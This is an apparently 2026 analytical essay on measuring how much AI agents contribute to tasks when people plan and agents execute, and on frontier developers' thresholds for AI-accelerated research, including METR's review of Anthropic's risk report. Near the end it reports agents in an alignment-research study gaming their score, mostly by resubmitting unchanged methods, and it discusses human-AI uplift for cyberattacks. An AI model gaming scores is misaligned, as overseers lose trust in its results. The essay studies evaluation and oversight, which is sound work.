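Task instructions do give the agent some help, but its score already includes that help. In the worked example, the agent finds a sound plan 10% of the time after reading the instructions. If the instructions contained a full plan, the figure would be close to 100% and further advice would add almost nothing. Clear instructions narrow the gap but may not close it, because a well-defined goal can leave most of the plan unspecified. For example, "Get this script under five hours at the same accuracy" is clear, but it gives no hint that the chip is waiting for data.

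Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined were attempts to answer benchmark questions, for which someone had already written down exactly what to find. Yet a quarter of the failures began when an agent chose or revised a plan.

The objection does show that the agent-alone score could also overstate what a model does. Instructions may be vaguer in ordinary use than in a test, and an agent that has to define its own problem for a careless user could do worse than its score suggests. The score could still understate what the model does with a careful user.

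### Whether the planner was dangerous already

Another objection is that someone who can guide an agent through a cyberattack could perhaps have carried it out without the agent. If so, most of the danger comes from the person, and restricting the model would prevent very little harm.

To answer this, an evaluator has to compare the pair with the person alone as well as with the agent alone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They then calculate two ratios. The uplift ratio divides the pair's performance by the person's alone, and the synergy ratio divides it by that of whichever does better alone.

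In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, people working with the AI solved 46 times as many tasks as the AI alone but only 1.65 times as many as people alone. Reporting only the first figure would credit the model with the participants' skill. The uplift over people alone was larger on the hard tasks, where people solved about 7% alone and 23% with AI, but those percentages imply two successes out of 30 alone and seven with AI, too few to rely on.

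How much the executor adds depends on who is planning. For example, an experienced criminal might know which systems to attack and in what order but be unable to write the code. This person never succeeds alone, and the agent from the worked example succeeds alone 6% of the time, but together they succeed 60% of the time. Neither was much of a threat without the other, so the objection fails completely in this case. The uplift ratio has no finite value because the person's own score is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning flag that calls for the highest scrutiny.

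An expert who already has every skill the task requires gains no skill from the agent, but may gain a great deal of speed and scale. Suppose the expert always succeeds at the 20-step task, which takes a full working day, and can plan it in ten minutes. Alone, they finish one job a day. If they spent the day writing 48 plans and left the rest to copies of the agent, they would complete about 29. The uplift ratio is 29 when measured by jobs per day but only 0.6 when measured by success per job, which makes the agent appear to worsen the expert's performance. Vaccaro and colleagues allow either measure, so an evaluator who picks only the success rate could miss most of the added risk.

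Such a large gain requires an agent that can work on its own. Participants in Luo and colleagues' experiment worked alongside their coding assistant, and their average time per task fell only from 53 minutes to 47, counting every failure as an hour. By contrast, the attackers in a 2025 espionage campaign left most of the hands-on work to an Anthropic model.

The objection is strongest when a well-staffed organisation has a single target. An intelligence agency attacking one ministry can assign its own specialists to the job, and an agent may only save it some money and time. A small group with thousands of possible targets cannot hire enough people to attack them all. An agent that follows plans well could matter a great deal to that group, even if it is very bad at making them.

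## The case for thresholds based on what people and AI achieve together

A company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its research can look at how fast its models are improving, without working out who did the planning. A threshold based on this kind of outcome would catch an agent that plans badly but executes well, if the agent made enough difference to the result.

The argument is strongest for AI R&D acceleration, because if AI improved fast enough, other threats could develop before anyone had prepared for them, even if people still chose every experiment. Anthropic argued in its first risk report, from February 2026, that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. A review by METR (2026) agreed, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. The review objected that Anthropic's argument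 overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

Outcomes are a poor basis for a threshold when the harm arrives all at once, because a model has to be restricted before a biological attack succeeds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons concern what people could do with a model's help, such as whether a well-funded team could manage without a world-leading specialist. The threshold for misaligned AI likewise depends on whether a system could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Only the threshold for automated research also uses a measured outcome.

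### Anthropic's doubling test

Under the July 2026 policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities as a whole improving at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

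Because progress in AI compounds, doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain. If AI sped up only the work on algorithms and computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in the year, which is three times their normal rate (3^3 = 27). So a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be well short of the threshold, as Anthropic points out in a footnote.

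Anthropic has changed this threshold several times. Its 2025 policies had separate levels for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work and for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described the acceleration as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could have meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified the definition in April. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list a further update to the threshold since February.

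The consequences of crossing it have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if a model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. When a model crosses the research threshold, the current policy calls for ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, systematic alignment tests and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

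### Assistants, acceleration and full automation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a "model autonomy" category, which the company replaced with AI self-improvement in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also dropped its "low" and "medium" levels and added research categories, which include a model's ability to replicate itself or prevent a shutdown. The self-improvement thresholds, however, concern research on AI.

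A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. This threshold applies to a composite system, since the researcher can still make the plans. Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. One sign would be an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The other would be making an improvement as large as a new model generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The second sign depends only on speed, so a company could in principle achieve it while people still planned the research.

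Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold before deploying it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and published a separate document on how it complies with Californian and European rules.

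Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. In the September 2025 edition, a model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Under the February 2025 edition, a model also reached the acceleration level if it *could* produce such a speed-up. Removing "could" made the test easier to apply, but it meant that a model could reach the level only after the acceleration had begun.

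### What the European code requires

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, define their own levels of risk and test their models against them. The code does not set a level of capability at which a developer has to stop. Developers have to assess risks including loss of control, and consider model abilities including automating AI research.

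The code asks for state-of-the-art elicitation. Evaluators have to match what realistic attackers could get out of the model. They also have to match the setting where the developer expects people to use it, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding and tools.

The code supports testing people and agents together but does not clearly require it. If a company expects its engineers to plan and its agents to execute, matching the expected setting seems to require a test with a human planner. However, the code's examples are about software, so a company could test the agent in the right scaffold with no human involved and argue that it had complied. The code also lists human uplift studies among the methods evaluators may use, but it does not single them out as necessary for autonomy.

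### A company where people choose the experiments

Suppose researchers at an AI company choose every experiment and agents run them all. Before the company had agents, a researcher spent one day choosing an experiment and four days running it. Agents can run it in half a day, so a cycle takes 1.5 days instead of five. Researchers cannot choose the next experiment until they have the previous result, but they still complete 3.3 times as many experiments.

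This calculation assumes that algorithms improve in proportion to the number of experiments and that computing power grows as before. In Anthropic's example, algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress, so if algorithms improve *a* times as fast, overall progress is (1 + *a*)/2 times as fast. For this company, that makes overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. The company's numbers are invented, and a real company might run short of chips for the extra experiments.

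With slower agents that need two days per experiment, a cycle takes three days. The researchers run 1.7 times as many experiments as before, and overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast.

| Threshold | What it requires | Fast agents (2.2 times) | Slow agents (1.3 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replace all research staff | Full automation | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthropic: double the rate of progress | Acceleration, observed or expected | Crossed | Not crossed |
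| OpenAI High | An assistant for every researcher | Crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI Critical: superhuman research scientist | Full automation | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| OpenAI Critical: a new generation in a fifth of the time | Measured acceleration | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Google DeepMind acceleration level | Measured acceleration | Probably crossed | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind automation level | Full automation of a team's work | Probably not crossed | Probably not crossed |

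This company wouldn't clearly meet any of the tests for full automation, however fast its agents become. The one possible exception is Google DeepMind's automation level, because "any team" could mean a single team. If one group at the company only ran experiments that others had chosen, agents would have automated all of that group's work. The company might also have met Anthropic's 2025 threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, because junior researchers often carry out plans made by senior ones.

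OpenAI's High threshold covers both versions of the company because the company's agents do at least as much for each researcher as a good assistant would. The European code would not settle either case, since each developer sets its own levels.

The results of the acceleration tests depend on how much of the original work was planning. If choosing an experiment had taken two of the five days and agents had cut the other three to half a day, a cycle would take 2.5 days. Overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast, short of Anthropic's threshold. If choosing took one day, even agents that did the rest instantly could raise the number of experiments only fivefold and overall progress threefold. The company could not meet OpenAI's fivefold test unless people also chose experiments faster.

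So the larger developers have already closed part of the gap for AI research. They can classify a model as dangerous without showing that it plans well, as long as they can measure how much it speeds up the work.

### Anthropic and METR on whether progress has doubled

METR (2026) considered that question when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. It asked whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Both questions are about the company's progress, regardless of who does the planning.

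Part of the evidence still came from giving the model tasks. METR had access through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Results like these can show that a model is capable of useful research work, but estimating how much faster a company is moving from them requires further assumptions. METR was not trying to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which did not rule out a doubling.

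The question of the threshold came up more directly over Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information* explains that the report also showed growth in capabilities accelerating, though not to double the rate before AI assistance.

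Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a reader with a background interest in cybersecurity, noted that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before. Models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests, so the tests could no longer measure the limits of their abilities.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

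The two organisations were closer than these statements suggest. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with what METR disclosed about the private one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the same report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

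Anthropic's conclusion is a fair reading of its policy. The policy requires a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects, and a central estimate just under two doesn't meet that requirement. Plausibility, a weaker standard, is enough only for the cause of the doubling. But METR asked whether anyone could be confident that the threshold had not been crossed, and clearly no one could. METR's question is the better one for a warning. METR's 2024 protocol has a rule for confidence intervals that span a threshold, and under that rule Anthropic would have had to treat this threshold as crossed in August.

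Later statements moved towards METR's position. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already met it. In its assessment of Anthropic, in which Cotra did not take part, METR estimated that the current rate was about twice the earlier one, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

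That range includes both a modest speed-up and one well past the threshold. The baseline is also somewhat uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already giving researchers some help. If that help had made progress 10% faster, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would be about 2.1 against a baseline without AI, which would move the result from below the threshold to above it.

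### Whether the warning comes too late

The most serious problem with a threshold based on outcomes is that the outcome has to happen first. METR's review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it discussed. Time horizons double in about that long, by Kinniment and colleagues' estimate, so when the public learned that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July, the most capable models were probably already well past it.

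Delays also matter more as progress accelerates. If progress is running at twice its normal rate, a four-month delay covers eight months' worth of ordinary progress. At the fivefold rate in OpenAI's Critical threshold, the same delay would cover 20 months' worth. OpenAI would also want to see several months of progress at that rate before it was sure the threshold had been met.

Anthropic partly addresses this by counting a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. But recent forecasts have been too low. Mowshowitz points out that even METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it examined Anthropic's data.

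A better reply is that developers can set the threshold far enough below the danger to leave time to respond. METR thought that the July models might have crossed the threshold but that catastrophic risk was still low, which fits this reply. If METR was right, the late warning did little damage that time. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

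Some of those earlier signs would have to come from testing agents. For example, before the invented company gave agents to every researcher, its managers could have measured how long the agents took to run a typical experiment. They would then have known whether a speed-up was coming, and whether it was likely to be closer to 1.3 or 2.2. They might not have learned this from a test in which agents did open-ended research alone, because the agents would also have had to choose the experiments.

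Outcome thresholds also rely partly on agent-alone scores. The public estimates of acceleration rely heavily on an index that combines models' results on many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, METR's staff were mostly judging progress on well-specified tasks. If models are improving much faster on those tasks than on messy ones, the index will exaggerate the acceleration that matters. But the scores are more useful here than in a threshold based on a fixed time horizon, because an error that affects every model equally mostly cancels out when evaluators compare rates of growth, as in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

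### Who holds the evidence

Anyone with access to a released model can test it, but only the developer knows how quickly its unreleased models are improving. Mowshowitz thinks a reader looking only at the public models could see one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised one estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

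A developer that controls the data can also present it favourably, even without meaning to. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about whether a model could do their work. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In August, the public learned that the acceleration was below two, but not how close to two it was.

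Anthropic's rules on outside review do not fully solve the problem. Anthropic must get a full review when a risk report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions. But it defines a highly capable model as one it has concluded is over the threshold for automated AI research, so it does not have to let outsiders check whether a model is over the threshold until it has decided that one is. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing directors, can request a review earlier.

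The same criticism applies to OpenAI. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* reports that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. OpenAI had used outside organisations for biology and cybersecurity. The essay proposes that independent bodies, not developers, should decide when a model has crossed a threshold. METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in partnership with the company in June 2026, but an evaluation of a model's autonomous abilities is not an audit of how quickly the company is making progress.

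Defenders of outcome thresholds can answer that developers may give outsiders the data, as Anthropic did with METR. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Brinsa reports that this was more access than METR had expected. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR to produce and share this kind of evidence, including on AI R&D acceleration. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them.

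This makes the developer's figures much more credible, but most people still have to take the evaluator's word for them because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR said some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

Agent-alone scores have a similar weakness when the model is unreleased. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's internal models during the assessment and worked from the company's records instead. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation in both cases. They can repeat an agent-alone test once the model is public, but they may never be able to reconstruct how fast a company was progressing in a particular month.

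Developers could at least remove the circularity from the rules. For instance, a company could promise an outside review whenever its own estimate came within 25% of the threshold, or above 1.5 for a threshold of two. Under this rule, Anthropic's private estimate in August would have triggered a review without the company first having to declare that it had crossed the threshold.

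## How much a supplied plan improves results

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight language models on 40 security tasks, once without guidance and once with a series of guiding questions. The tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The last guiding question was always "What is the flag?", so success required finding the flag in both runs.

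| Model | Solved without guidance | Solved with guiding questions | Guiding questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
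| Llama 3 70B | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

The questions helped surprisingly little. The average success rate rose from 9.7% to 10.9%, or from 31 solved tasks to 35 out of 320. Llama 3.1 405B gained three tasks and GPT-4o gained two, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without guidance, lost one, a difference that could easily be luck.

One reason is that the questions were only a partial plan. In one task, a website requires a password and a one-time code. The guiding questions are which file contains the password, which file contains the flaw in the code check, which operator in that file is at fault, and what type of value gets past the check (a boolean, or true-or-false value). The next question is "What is the flag?" The agent knows what to look for and in what order, but still has to work out how to use its answers to break in. A much fuller plan would have been "Log in with the password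 from this file and send a boolean instead of the code."

This last part seems to have been hard, since OpenAI's o1-preview solved 47% of the steps on average but retrieved the flag in only 10% of the tasks. The questions revealed some facts as well as the order of the steps. In the website task, GPT-4o failed to name the file with the flaw, but the next question included the name, and the agent went on to find the flag. Some of the gain from guidance may therefore have come from those facts rather than from the planning.

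Guidance did let GPT-4o solve one task that had taken the fastest human team 52 minutes. No model working without guidance solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

These results are out of date. Leading models had time horizons of less than an hour in 2024, while Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. Cybench measured the effect of guiding questions on weak agents, many of which could not have carried out a good plan even if given one.

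### What goes wrong when the plan is complete

In a September 2025 study, Sinha and colleagues gave models the whole plan and all the necessary knowledge, so any remaining mistakes had to be in execution.

The task is to keep a running total. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to the total. If "chair" is −30, "river" is 45 and "apple" is 12, the total after each word is −30, 15 and 27. The list of words is the plan, and the dictionary is the knowledge.

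If a model is right on each step with probability *p*, the number of steps it can take before its chance of a perfect run drops to *s* is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run drops to 50% after about 69 steps, since ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) is about 69. With 99.9% accuracy, it takes about 693 steps. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the task a model can complete half the time about ten times as long. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake.

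In practice, accuracy fell as the models went on. Nearly all the models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first step, but the overall accuracy of even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant per-turn accuracy of 95.5% would also fall to about 50% overall after 15 turns, so a model that started near 100% must have become less accurate along the way.

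Sinha and colleagues tested whether models do worse as a conversation goes on simply because the record of it gets longer, or because their earlier mistakes lead them to make more. They rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong. Even with no errors in the record, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. In very large models, the effect of length almost disappeared, but the effect of earlier errors remained.

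Models that answered immediately were less accurate when the record contained earlier errors, plausibly because training teaches a model to predict likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 no longer depended on the errors in the record, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

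Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These results are not directly comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, because that model answered without reasoning and had to keep the total correct from one turn to the next.

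The study shows how much can still go wrong when models have a perfect plan, but it cannot show how much the plan helps, since no model had to work without one. It also gives evaluators a reason not to attribute every failure on a long task to poor planning. Sinha and colleagues point out that models that failed on long puzzles had followed the correct plan for many steps before making a mistake, though other researchers had taken these failures as evidence that models cannot reason.

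However, adding numbers is much easier than working as an agent. The addition task has one correct plan, nothing unexpected happens, and the model never has to choose between many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks.

A supplied plan can improve results more when the agent executes steps more reliably. In the earlier 20-step example, a plan raised the agent's success rate from 6% to 60%. If that agent made only one error in 10,000 steps, the plan would raise its success rate from 10% to almost 100%. Agents execute real steps much less reliably than additions, but the point holds for any improvement in execution that leaves planning unchanged.

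A helper can also improve execution without planning anything. For models that answered without reasoning, deleting earlier turns made them less likely to repeat mistakes, while asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. A person who deletes a failed attempt before giving the next instruction might therefore get better work from the agent, even if the instruction is no better.

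### Plans written by models

Plan-and-Act, the 2025 system for web tasks, trains its planner and executor separately. If it beats a single agent, the cause could be a better plan, a better-trained executor, or both. To separate the effects of the planner and the executor, an experiment has to change one and keep the other fixed.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, from September 2026, comes close to doing this. It compares three ways of running the same model:

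- **No plan.** The model sees the task and chooses one action at a time.
- **A written plan.** The model first writes a plan, which then becomes part of its instructions. Nothing forces the model to follow it.
- **A plan with a matching executor.** The model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and software runs the task in that way. The software may follow a fixed list, revise the list after each step, or give subgoals to separate workers. The fourth kind is a search, which carries out several candidate plans and has a judge pick the best result.

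The researchers tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The benchmarks include ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), and Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks). The table shows success rates averaged over the three models. The last column uses whichever kind of plan turned out best for each model on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | No plan | Written plan | Matching executor, model chooses | Matching executor, best kind |
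|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 36% | 39% | 65% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| WebArena | 37% | 37% | 43% | 51% |
| Mind2Web | 5.0% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 8.5% |

Writing a plan raised the average success rate across all 12 pairings of a model and a benchmark only slightly, from 25.3% to 25.9%. The rate rose in six pairings and fell in the other six. Adding an executor that matched the model's chosen kind of plan raised the average to 36.9%, so almost all of the improvement came from how the software ran the plan.

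Some of that improvement came from extra attempts. A search carries out several plans in full, so it gets several chances at each task. On ALFWorld, the subgoal executor with three attempts had a higher success rate than the search for all three models.

The fixed-list executor is a cleaner comparison because it makes one plan and follows it without changes. It scored higher than the written plan on ALFWorld (54% to 39%), SWE-bench Verified (31% to 24%) and Mind2Web (7.7% to 3.9%), but lower on WebArena (34% to 37%). Making an agent stick to its plan therefore usually helped, even without extra attempts. The WebArena result may reflect the difficulty of planning a route through a website before seeing its pages, although a three-point difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

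The written plan did so little partly because agents often departed from it. On ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench Verified, agents carried out the steps in the planned order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. They kept to the order less often when plans were longer, with rates of 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven steps on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because software judged whether an agent had followed its plan. When two people judged a sample of 100 runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The software agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

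The result is limited evidence about supplied plans, because the same model wrote the plan and carried it out. The agent received only ideas it could have produced itself. A plan written by an expert or a much stronger model could add far more than 0.6 points.

Still, the study shows that a plan can look good without leading to success. An AI judge gave DeepSeek's written plans an average of 2.84 out of 3 on ALFWorld, as high as for any other arrangement, but the model then completed only 48% of the tasks. With its search plans, which scored 2.53, it completed 91%. No arrangement showed a correlation above 0.18 between a plan's score and success. The judge's scoring may partly explain the low correlations, since giving most plans nearly full marks does not separate good plans from very good ones.

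This suggests that when a person plans and an AI executes, how the person delivers the plan may matter as much as its content. An engineer who writes a note and leaves provides something like the written plan, while one who gives the agent one step at a time acts more like the matching executor, because the agent cannot skip ahead. If leading models follow written plans more faithfully than these smaller ones, the difference between the two methods would shrink.

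It also matters which planning skill the agent lacks. The models often chose a kind of plan that was not the best one. Using each model's best single kind throughout would have raised success by 12 points on ALFWorld and 8 on WebArena, although some of that gain may have come from the extra attempts in a search. On three of the four benchmarks, even a perfect choice for every task scored within three points of trying the best single kind three times. A planner who knows which kind of plan generally suits the model and the work could therefore help a good deal, but picking a different kind for each task may help no more than a few retries would.

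This makes it hard to credit a model with planning ability when the scaffold does some of the work. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues describe working out how much ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold as one of the field's most important open measurement problems. They report that the scaffold, not the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. An evaluator who sees a low score might therefore suspect weak planning when the agent needs a better scaffold.

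### Whether planning now lags execution

If models have become good at executing plans but are still poor at making them, a supplied plan should help them more than it helped 2024 models. METR's November 2026 results partly support this prediction.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks with checkable answers. An agent that completes a 27-hour task must repeatedly decide what to do next, so these results show good planning as well as good execution. A supplied plan therefore has less room to improve results on this kind of work, at least for tasks within the model's horizon.

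Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are also improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no design was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

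One likely cause of the gap is how models are trained. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, which works well when software can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

Judgement is different from planning, however. Scoring an argument takes judgement but little planning, while a long programming project takes a lot of planning and has a clear test at the end. So METR's results do not show that models are generally worse at planning than at execution. They better fit the narrower claim that models are worse at choosing what to do when they cannot quickly find out whether they chose well.

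According to the same article, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Poor planning could explain the difference, but so could longer tasks, missing context or vaguer instructions.

### When people set the target

Some research can also be checked quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave problems of this kind to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

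People had already made the most open-ended decisions by choosing the failures, selecting three to five benchmarks for each, and setting limits on what the agents could do. An agent then read about earlier work, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

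The agents made progress on all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

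The study also tested supplied plans directly. In 30 runs, the agents began with a person's idea. They had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could switch to another approach if that clearly worked better. In 30 other runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

That is good evidence that a strong agent with a clear target and quick feedback may not need a person to tell it where to start. It is weaker evidence about good plans in general, because many of the supplied ideas were poor. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the safety score without damaging the model's general abilities. A bad start also did the agents little harm, because they had many chances to recover and could try another method half an hour later.

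Other kinds of help seemed to matter more. In runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score when they had a survey of earlier research and 21% without it. Removing the forum where they shared results reduced the figure from 23% to 17%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran each version only once, so these differences are only suggestive, but the agents may have gained more from knowing what others had tried than they would have from a person's advice on what to try next.

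The choice of target also mattered. When the agents tried to improve a single benchmark, the results did not carry over to other tests. People had therefore made a valuable planning decision before the agents started, by selecting several benchmarks that measured the same failure in different ways. The finding that agents did not need human direction applies only to the planning that remained.

A fixed target can also lead an agent to raise the score without solving the problem. The researchers identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The study did not report any method produced by cheating as a success, but somebody had to design the checks that caught the cheating.

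A second model could push the agents toward unusual ideas, where one might expect a human planner to be most useful. On their own, the agents tended to follow the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. When the researchers added a judge that accepted only sufficiently novel proposals, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy, compared with 36 for the human ideas. For power seeking, it rose from 42 to 66, compared with 41. The new method did much better on power seeking in open-ended audits but worse on sycophancy.

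### Choosing what to research

In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton used a test without quick feedback. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Her *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance, and one scored below it. On its face, this contrasts strikingly with the rapid improvement on checkable tasks.

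But the sample has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points in either direction. The best model in August was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the November results do not show that models have become worse. They do make it unlikely that the newer models have caught up with people. The experts' labels are also imperfect, since people matched them only about three-quarters of the time.

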